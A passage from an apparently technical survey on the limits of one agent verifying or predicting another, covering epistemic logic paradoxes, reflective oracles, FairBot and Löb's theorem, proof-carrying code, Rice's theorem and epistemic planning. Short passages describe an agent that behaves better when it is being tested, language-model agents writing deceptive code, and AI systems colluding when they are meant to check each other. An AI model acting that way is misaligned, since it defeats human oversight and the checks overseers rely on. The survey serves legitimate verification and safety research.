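- If Ann does not believe Bob is wrong, then in some state she considers possible for him, he considers her actual state possible. But he considers possible only states in which she believes he is wrong, so she does believe it.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot have this belief. Brandenburger and Keisler show that every model of two agents' beliefs has a similar hole if the agents' language includes first-order logic (which has "not", "and", "every" and "some") and can express what each agent considers possible. A hole is a statement that is true of one agent in some state but that the other can never assume. In some models, the hole may be a statement as simple as "Bob rules nothing out".

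Counting shows why a finite model cannot contain every possible assumption. If B has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so A needs at least seven states, one for each set it could assume. But A's seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so B needs at least 127 states, and so on. The theorem is stronger because it holds even if the agents only need to be able to assume sets that their language can describe.

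Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, show that the argument is a two-agent version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. The contradiction depends on the word "not". Brandenburger and Keisler construct models without holes for a language that lacks this word, but in that language A could not say that B does *not* believe the corridor is occupied.

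Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox with the sentence "*p* is true but I do not believe *p*". An agent can't believe that sentence if its beliefs are consistent and it believes that it has them. In the Brandenburger-Keisler case, consistency alone rules out Ann's belief.

The theorem is only a limited problem for A, because A needs a model that works for one property of the corridor, not one that contains every belief. A already has to stop at some level of nesting for practical reasons. But the theorem means that A cannot make its model safe just by adding beliefs until none are missing.

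### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues nevertheless found a large set of strategies that solves the grain of truth problem. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query. Each query is about whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. That program may also query the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

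This seems to raise the same problem as matching pennies. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's prediction.

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the oracle must give |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | "no" |
| 70% | 30% | "no" |
| 50% | 50% | either |
| 0% | 100% | "yes" |

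The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random. Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle answers this question by tossing a fair coin. It may also choose its answer when a program might run forever without output, as long as its answers are consistent with each other.

The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and this oracle. Three steps show that it contains best responses to beliefs about itself:

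1. List all the programs. If a program sometimes fails to produce a move, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability, so every program on the list gives a complete strategy.
2. Give each strategy a positive prior probability. A program with the oracle can combine them into a single forecast of what the other player will do.
3. To choose between two moves, estimate how much each is worth on a scale from 0 to 1. Write a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2, and ask the oracle whether this is greater than one half. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is a best response.

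A player who believes the other is using some strategy in this set therefore has a best response in the same set. Wyeth and colleagues used this to prove that such players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. They say the 2016 paper had not fully proved this. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up playing close to half heads and half tails.

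If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, but neither changes its strategy because each starts out almost certain that doing so would bring it zero reward forever. The players can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which each regularly picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts on it for a while. This brings both players close to best responses, but it relies on experiments, which could cause collisions in the corridor.

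### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and colleagues' program answers more and more questions with increasing precision, and when it finds that its answers can't be extended consistently, it changes some of them. Every answer eventually settles, but A could never be sure that the latest change was the last. A could stop the program at any time and use the current answer, but without an error bound like the ones in the previous section.

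Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify their result's requirement that all players use the same oracle. Suppose A and B each drive into the corridor if they predict that the other will wait. "A goes first" and "B goes first" are both consistent predictions, and different oracles could give different ones. If A's oracle predicts that B will wait and B's predicts that A will wait, both drive in. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is much harder to assume for robots from two companies.

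Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because its assumptions are different.

| | Foster and Young | Wyeth and colleagues, in a known game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Drawn from a continuous range | Computable by a program |
| What players share | The record of moves and the distribution of payoffs | The record of moves and an oracle |
| Priors | Any | Some probability for every strategy in the set |
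| Exact ties between moves | Have probability zero | The oracle can create them |
| Outcome | Someone never learns to predict | Both eventually predict accurately |

This depends on heads and tails being worth exactly the same to the players. The oracle can make them equal by choosing how to complete programs that might run forever, which adjusts the players' beliefs. Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the set fails the third requirement. It contains a randomising strategy that is certain to depart eventually from any given deterministic strategy in the set.

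Real robots store payoffs to a limited number of digits, so ties between moves are possible but rare, and the robots have no oracle to create them. Foster and Young's assumptions therefore seem closer to reality when two strangers compete and each calculates its best move exactly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Most of the agents described so far predict other agents but treat their own choices as separate from what they predict. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that use a single model to predict both what they will observe and what they will do. This lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. For example, two AI systems built from the same base model may well respond to the same situation in the same way.

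Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an agent that it thinks has a 90% chance of making the same choice as A. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 points to each player and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If A treats its choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. If A instead holds its estimate of the other's move fixed, defecting is better whatever that estimate is. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is rational. Meulemans and colleagues choose the first, partly because it makes cooperation possible. (The next section covers agents that cooperate by reading each other's source code.)

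They prove that if these agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions become accurate and their behaviour settles close to a new kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does nearly as well as possible given its beliefs, including those about its similarity to the others. They extend reflective oracles to these agents to supply the grain of truth. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about agents that use it.

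If A and B run the same software and reach opposite ends of the corridor at the same moment, A's decision to drive in is evidence that B will drive in too. A would miss this if it modelled B as independent of itself. But their software may differ in ways that affect this decision, so A would still need evidence of how similar they are.

### Checking a target that reacts

Suppose B wants to get in A's way, so it drives in whenever it expects A to drive in. A drives in only if it concludes from its check that B will wait. If B can work out the result of the check, both robots drive in when A concludes that B will wait, and both wait when A concludes that B will drive in. A is wrong about B either way, because it modelled B's behaviour as independent of the result.

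A can model this dependence by making B's behaviour depend on the risk A calculates. Suppose that when A calculates a risk *q* of up to 30%, B drives in with probability 0.30 − *q*. If A calculates 5%, the true risk is 25%. Only a figure of 15% is correct once B has reacted to it. If B's reaction changes smoothly with A's figure, at least one correct figure exists. If B switches abruptly, there may be none unless B randomises at the switching point, as the oracle does. A can calculate a correct figure only if it knows how B reacts, and even then the risk may be too high for A to drive in.

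More data may not solve this, because B may adapt to A's behaviour while A is still collecting its log. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows for adaptation, but it guarantees accurate predictions only eventually, not by any particular time. A model checker also searches situations that never arise in play, and Leike and colleagues point out that agents who have to learn the game as they play generally don't learn what the others would do in those situations.

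A can reduce the problem of B reacting to its predictions by revealing less about them. In Foster and Young's argument, B learns about A's prediction by seeing A act on it. A separate monitor that reports only to the warehouse manager gives B less information, although B may still notice what the manager does with the reports.

A can also rely on properties that hold whatever B believes or decides, like the earlier limit based on B's top speed. In matching pennies, A can choose its side by tossing a fair coin. If B can't see or predict the toss, A wins half the time on average, whatever B does. A doesn't need a model of how B thinks to be sure of this, but to win more often, it has to predict B again.

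## When agents can read each other's code or ask for a proof

If B's manufacturer published B's program, A could read it to find the low-battery routine without waiting for B's battery to run low, and could check the program as a designer would. But B may read A's program too, and may act differently depending on what it finds.

Game theorists study this situation with a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. In the table, A's points come first in each pair, and a lone defector gets 4 points instead of the 5 used earlier.

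| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As before, if neither player can see how the other decides, both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

### Cooperating only with copies

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004 Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different program if the other player doesn't change theirs.

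One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that several researchers found this program independently, the first in 1984.

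Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and point out that it is fragile. If B's programmer adds a comment to the code, the two programs still work the same way, but they now defect against each other. Two robot companies would never write identical programs by chance. A could keep a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to check each one first.

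A would do better to look at what B's program does. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit this rule. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier attempt that used model checking to search for such consistent outcomes. There are often several or none, so the search doesn't determine what a program should do. If A instead runs B's program, and B's program runs A's, neither ever finishes.

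### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' solution is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements such as "this program cooperates" and "a proof of this statement exists". As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

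When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first. In fact both FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that Löb published in 1955. If □φ means "a proof of φ exists" and ⊢ means "Peano arithmetic proves", the theorem is:

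If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some particular statement φ, it can prove φ itself. The proof uses a statement that refers to itself:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose ψ is provable. Then □ψ → φ is provable. So is □ψ, because the system can verify the proof of ψ line by line. Together these prove φ, so □ψ → □φ.
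3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is just what ψ states, so the steps so far prove ψ.
5. Since ψ is provable, step 3 gives φ.

Now let *c*<sub>A</sub> mean "A cooperates" and *c*<sub>B</sub> mean "B cooperates", where both run FairBot. Peano arithmetic proves each line of the following table.

| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*c*<sub>B</sub> → *c*<sub>A</sub> | If a proof that B cooperates exists, A finds it and cooperates |
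| 2 | □*c*<sub>A</sub> → *c*<sub>B</sub> | The same for B |
| 3 | □(*c*<sub>A</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>B</sub>) → (□*c*<sub>A</sub> ∧ □*c*<sub>B</sub>) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(*c*<sub>A</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>B</sub>) → (*c*<sub>A</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>B</sub>) | From lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | *c*<sub>A</sub> ∧ *c*<sub>B</sub> | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

The argument uses nothing about the two programs except lines 1 and 2, so the programs may be written in different languages. They may even use different proof systems, if these have enough in common.

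FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails, but that search would succeed if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

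### Proofs of limited length

A FairBot that searches for proofs of any length may never stop. Critch's version, FairBot<sub>*k*</sub>, considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for such searches, which implies that two copies of FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> cooperate once *k* is large enough. More generally, any two programs cooperate if each does so whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

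The theorem needs a proof system that can describe any computation, abbreviate long expressions and write the number *k* in about log *k* characters. It also needs a limit on how much longer proofs become when the system reasons about its own proofs. Step 2 above turns a proof of ψ into a longer proof that ψ is provable, and the longer proof must still fit within the limit. Critch thought it reasonable to expect its length to grow only in proportion to the length of the original proof.

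Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof in 2026 while auditing open problems. Critch corrected one of the theorem's conditions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, then proved the result for one specific proof system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They didn't have to assume proportional growth, because they proved a weaker limit that is good enough.

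The theorem proves that a large enough *k* exists but doesn't give its value, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues consider the proof search itself impractical, so they prove what these programs would do without running them. The same impracticality would keep A from using FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> in a warehouse.

One of their results concerns how A should treat a program that it can't fully analyse. They matched FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> with its mirror image, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs and a proof leaves the proof valid and the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. So both fail, FairBot defects, and its mirror image cooperates and gets nothing, however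 high the limit is. If A trusts B unless it can prove that B is dangerous, it may miss a real danger that has no short enough proof.

A strict A may also reject a harmless B. If B cooperates only because its own proof search failed, A has to prove that the search failed, and that proof may be longer than any B's search considered. In several such pairings, the outcome depends on how long these proofs have to be, which is an open question.

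### Running the other program

Oesterheld suggested a simpler approach in 2019. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05. A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, but each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and ending the chain. Each program above it then copies that move. The chain has 20 runs on average and exceeds 100 about 0.6% of the time. A program that always defects would get 4 points with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.15, so its owner would do better to cooperate and get 3.

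This needs no proof, so it works even if B runs on a neural network that nobody can analyse. But the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a defector 5% of the time, which is too often if cooperating means driving in on the assumption that B will wait. Reducing ε to 0.001 makes this rarer but increases the average chain to 1,000 runs.

With three players, each run may start two more, and at ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 on average, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the list with some of the first numbers removed, so it has fewer levels left and cannot tell that it is in a simulation. Such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs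 that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, whereas without the shared list they cannot sustain all the outcomes that programs like CliqueBot can.

If a program can't tell it is in a simulation, it can't do what the B that waits for cameras does and behave better for the test. To hide the simulation, A would have to supply everything B's program reads, including its sensor data and clock, and make all of it convincing.

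Oesterheld's 2022 paper shows that two companies need not choose the same design. FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a fourth design, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's, all cooperate with each other. For example, if FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if the other's cooperation is provable, so if that cooperation is provable, it happens. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs one change, since the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with a defector. At ε = 0.05, the strictest requirement PrudentBot can set is that the other program defect against defectors at least 95% of the time. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

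### Language models as readers of code

In practice, A would probably give B's code to a language model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names replaced, and 84% with every name scrambled. Models were less accurate on programs that used randomness. Newer models would probably do better, but A could answer a question this narrow by simply running B's program, as the researchers did to get the correct answers.

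They also had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on the history of play after that. Agents told to deceive where it helped wrote more code that seemed designed to mislead their opponents, but they did not earn much more than those opponents. A should still expect that some code it reads was written to fool it.

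People have had trouble with this task too. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 contest between programs that could read each other's code, in which the three best entries ignored the code and played at random. In Glass's own tournament, each player's strategy is a short text, and Claude Opus 4.6 decides from the two texts whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, the best was to share only with those who would share in return, and the worst was never to share. When both players used the best strategy, sharing and not sharing were both consistent with the text, and the model chose sharing. Players whose strategies are worded differently can still cooperate, but the model sometimes misjudges a strategy. In this game, an agent loses about five times as much from being misread by others as from misreading them.

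### Trusting an agent that reasons equally well

Löb's theorem also limits what A can verify. Suppose B will meet situations that A can't foresee, and A wants to let it take any action that B can prove safe. B uses the same axioms as A. To justify this, A would like to prove, for every action *x*, that

□safe(*x*) → safe(*x*).

By Löb's theorem, A can prove "if B proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if A can already prove that the action is safe. So A can't approve B's proofs in advance, and has to find each one itself. If A could prove the general rule that whatever B proves is true, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, and from that every other false statement.

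Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for an agent that designs its own successor, and called it the Löbian obstacle. The entry on tiling agents at LessWrong, an online forum, is about how the first agent in a line of self-improving agents can trust all the later ones to keep its goals. The FairBots don't face this obstacle because they need the implication to hold for only one statement, and their own code makes it hold.

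A can avoid this problem by using stronger axioms than B. Suppose B uses Peano arithmetic and A adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A can then trust any proof by B that its program never enters an occupied corridor. If the program did enter one, a record of its steps up to that moment would prove it. Peano arithmetic would then prove both that the program never enters and that it does, which contradicts A's extra axiom. But if B trusts its own successor in the same way, that successor must use weaker axioms than B, and after enough successors the axioms are too weak for the method to work. A and B also can't both trust each other this way, because two consistent systems of this kind can't each prove the other consistent.

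A could also use a probability before it finds a proof. Levine describes logical induction, which gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, like a share in a market. No trader with limited computing time and limited losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A could treat the price of "B's program cooperates" as the probability that the statement is true, but a high price doesn't guarantee that B will cooperate.

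### When B supplies the proof

The obstacle applies to proofs that A hasn't seen. If B hands over the proof, A can check it line by line without having to trust B's reasoning in general. Checking is routine, even when finding the proof takes great ability.

Proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s, uses this difference to check programs from strangers. A publishes a safety rule, such as "the program never sends the 'enter' command after a message that the corridor is occupied". B sends its program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. A's checker uses the code and the rule to work out what has to be proved, then tests whether the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program on the way, A accepts it only if the proof still shows that it obeys the rule.

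The Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues show that a prover can be far more capable than its checker. Agents running on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Nobody has to trust those agents, because a much smaller program, the Lean kernel, checks every theorem. A reader still has to trust the kernel and an existing library of logic, and read ten definitions to see that the theorems mean what they should. Agent A would have to examine its safety rule just as carefully.

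If the proof is too long for A to read, A can use an interactive proof, in which it asks B random questions. Suppose B's program has two yes-or-no inputs, *x* ("battery low") and *y* ("running late"), and enters an occupied corridor only if both are 1. The product *xy* is 1 in that dangerous case and 0 in the other three, so adding up *xy* over all four cases gives the number of dangerous ones. The correct total is 1, but B claims it is 0. A and B do all their arithmetic using remainders after division by 101, and A accepts only formulas whose graphs are straight lines.

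1. A asks for the sum over *y*, as a formula in *x*. The correct formula is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support its claim, B has to send a false formula, such as 0.
2. A picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, to replace *x*. By B's formula, the remaining sum should be 0, although it is really 37.
3. A asks for the remaining expression as a formula in *y*. The correct formula is 37*y*, but B has to send another false one to match, such as 0 again.
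4. A picks a second random number, say 58, and works out 37 × 58 itself. The remainder is 25, but B's formula gives 0, so A rejects the claim.

A false straight line agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the chance that B goes undetected is at most about 2%. Using a larger number than 101 makes this chance negligible. With 40 inputs there are over a trillion cases. B has to add them all up, but A needs only 40 rounds and one calculation of its own.

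Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that a fast checker can use an interactive proof to verify the answer to any question that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include the hard problems of model checking beliefs and intentions described earlier. B still has to do the work, which may take exponential time. A also still needs a formula for what B's program does, as in the example, and for a large neural network that formula is enormous. B's manufacturer could instead add a short program between the network and the motors to block the "enter" command when the corridor is occupied, and prove that this program works.

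### Whether the published code is the code that runs

All of this assumes that the code A reads is the code that controls B. If B can show A a cooperative program and run a different one, A gains nothing from reading the code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

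Partial information can still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs, each of which received only an uncertain signal about which opponent it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became stable once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty. At 80%, the signal had to remove 48% of the uncertainty, and at 100% it had to remove all of it. These figures come from one small set of programs and one kind of signal, and a second kind gave different results. Duclaux and colleagues regard such cooperation as a risk when AI systems are supposed to check each other on people's behalf, because it then amounts to collusion.

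A secure chip in B could help by signing a fingerprint of the program B has loaded, which A can compare with the fingerprint of the published code. A has to trust the chip and its maker. The fingerprint has to cover any other files that affect B's behaviour, such as neural network weights, and it cannot cover decisions that B receives from a remote server.

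## What no checking agent can decide

Suppose A has B's complete program and knows that B runs it. A may still be unable to find out whether B will ever drive into the corridor, because no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program called Halt could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G loops forever if Halt's answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When G receives its own code, Halt's answer is wrong either way, so Halt can't exist.

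A general checker for robots can't exist either. Suppose a program called Check could correctly determine, from any robot's program, whether the robot will ever send the command "enter".

1. Take any program M and any input for it.
2. Write a robot program that runs M on this input internally, without moving the robot, and sends "enter" if M stops.
3. The robot sends "enter" exactly when M stops, so Check's answer about the robot is also the answer about M.
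4. Check could therefore do what Halt was supposed to do, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in ordinary code. A program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. In tests of up to a million steps, the program never performs the forbidden action.

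In 1953 Rice extended the result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The proof is similar. A program that does nothing forever either has the property or lacks it. Suppose it lacks it, and choose some program *q* that has it. Now write a program that silently runs M and, if M stops, behaves like *q*. This program has the property exactly when M stops. (If the idle program has the property, choose a *q* that lacks it.)

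Rice's theorem rests on three premises. The procedure has to work for all programs in a language that can express any computation, and those programs can use unlimited time and memory. The property must depend on what a program does, so "the code contains no 'enter' command" doesn't qualify. And the procedure must always give the right answer eventually.

If "B never enters" is false, A can always prove that by running B's program until B enters. If it is true, A cannot always prove it, because however long A runs the program without incident, B may enter at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that "B eventually answers every request" is harder to check, because no procedure can confirm all the programs that have this property, and none can confirm all those that lack it. B may answer one request and not the next, and it may still answer a request that has gone unanswered so far.

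### Ways round the theorem

A only needs to know about one B, so it doesn't need a procedure that works for all programs. If B's code has no "enter" command and no way to create one, A can settle the question at once. For the Goldbach program, A would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. A needs a new argument for each program, and it can't be sure its search for one will ever end.

Real robots also have limited memory. If B has *m* bits of memory and receives no input, it has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If it hasn't entered after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. With input, a model checker has to follow every possible input from each state. The question is therefore decidable, but not necessarily practical to answer, since 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle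 also proves that a checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory needs roughly *m* bits itself. With much less, one of those programs would have room to run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

A could instead use a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". The Linux kernel has one for small extension programs, called eBPF programs, and rejects any it can't prove safe. Rejecting every unproven program also excludes some harmless ones. Suppose B searches for a certificate from A's checker that B is safe, and enters if it finds one. If the checker never certifies a dangerous program, it can't certify B. B therefore searches forever and never enters, so it is safe, but A can't accept it. Pérez-Acle shows that this B need only be slightly longer than the checker.

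Such cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. Methods that never gave a wrong verdict could determine whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases. However, programs this short are a poor guide to a real robot's software.

B's manufacturer could also make B easy to check. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a language in which a program can compute anything but can't act directly. It can only issue an "intent", a short record of the action it requests, such as "enter the corridor". A separate runtime checks each intent against a list of rules and either carries it out or rejects it. The premise that the property is about the program's behaviour no longer applies, because the runtime judges one finite record at a time. The runtime still can't determine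 in advance whether B will ever request entry. B's manufacturer has to write the whole program in this language, and A has to trust the runtime and whatever informs it that the corridor is occupied.

### Why a deadline does not make the check cheap

A may care only about the next *T* steps of B's program. It can then run the program for *T* steps and see what happens. This gives up any assurance about later steps, and A may need the answer sooner than that. The diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time, rules out a general shortcut:

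1. B runs A's checker on B's own code, asking whether B will enter within *T* steps.
2. If the checker answers "no" in time, B enters at once. If it answers "yes", B stays out until the *T* steps are over.
3. Either answer is wrong, so a checker that is always right can't finish early enough for B to react.

The checker must therefore take about *T* steps on this B, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. B's code can still be short, because a deadline of a billion steps takes only 30 bits to write down. For a machine with *m* bits of memory, the relevant deadline can reach 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps.

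Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a program to defeat each checker. The only checker that wasn't defeated simulated the program all the way to the deadline. A checker that simulated half that many steps was wrong every time, because the program acted just after the simulation ended.

The argument shows that some programs can't be predicted, but most may be predictable. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Running the programs for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs (24 instructions), but running them for 128 steps missed none at any length. If A's computer is much faster than B's and A knows what input B will receive, A can also run B's program to the end before B finishes running A's checker.

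### Plans that depend on nested beliefs

A model checker can evaluate any belief formula in a given finite model. But A may want to know whether *some* sequence of messages and sensor readings would make B believe that A will give way. This is the plan existence problem in epistemic planning, which is to decide whether some sequence of events from a given list leads from a starting model to a goal.

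Events that an agent might miss can keep adding worlds to the model, so a search may never run out of new models. The first undecidability proof, from 2011, used three agents and events that changed facts as well as beliefs. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Aucher and Bolander proved that two agents are enough, even if events change only beliefs. They also proved that no procedure can check every property of agents' beliefs after an event repeats any number of times. A therefore has no general way to verify that B will never form a particular belief, however often the two exchange messages.

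Achilleos (2026) showed in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that the problem remains undecidable when the condition for an event can mention beliefs about facts but not beliefs about beliefs. The proof uses a puzzle that no program can solve in general. Each type of domino has a string of digits on the top and another on the bottom, and the puzzle is to decide whether dominoes of the given types, each used any number of times, can be laid in a row so that the digits along the top match those along the bottom.

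| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

Here the order 1, 3, 2, 3 gives 101110011 on both sides. In Achilleos's planning problem, each early event adds a domino to the model by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. Later events remove matching digits from the ends of the two chains. A plan reaches the goal exactly when it can remove everything, which means the puzzle has a solution.

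The problem becomes decidable if the conditions for events mention only facts. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that, under this restriction, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the events also change no facts, and NP-complete for some simple events such as public announcements. But the restriction also prevents A from modelling a B that sends a message only when it believes that A is waiting.

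*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) restricts what agents can know instead. It adds the rule that if A knows that B knows something, B also knows that A knows it. This limits the size of the models, so the search has to end. The rule also excludes cases where A secretly watches B check the corridor and find it free, because A would know that B knows the corridor is free, but B wouldn't know that A knows it.

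### Strategies for agents that see different things

Suppose A works with a third robot, C. A sees only the west end of the corridor and C only the east end, but each remembers everything it has seen. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express questions about what a team can enforce, such as whether A and C can guarantee that nobody ever blocks the corridor, whatever B does.

Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, proved that no procedure can answer every model-checking question of this kind, even though each game has only finitely many states. A strategy may depend on the whole history of the game, so there are infinitely many strategies to consider.

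The proof turns any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape, into a game for two teammates and an opponent. Different runs of the game represent different cells of the tape. When a teammate can't tell two runs apart, it has to act the same way in both, and this carries information from one cell to the next. The teammates can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never stops.

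If the robots had no memory, a checker could try every strategy, but it would miss any that depend on what happened earlier. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, let agents remember the past and make the problem decidable by requiring their observations to form a hierarchy. Robots A and C, at opposite ends of the corridor, don't meet this requirement because neither sees everything the other sees.

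### Two agents that predict each other's answers

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a limit that would hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. His "inference device" can represent anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. It has a setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and a yes-or-no conclusion. Both are functions of the entire history of the universe. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

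If agents A and B can each infer the other's conclusion, then some setup guarantees that A correctly answers "Will B answer yes?", and another guarantees that B correctly answers "Will A answer no?" But if they are asked these questions at the same time, they can't both be correct, because A's answer would have to match B's while B's would have to differ from A's.

- If A answers "yes", B must answer "yes" too, and B is right only if A answers "no".
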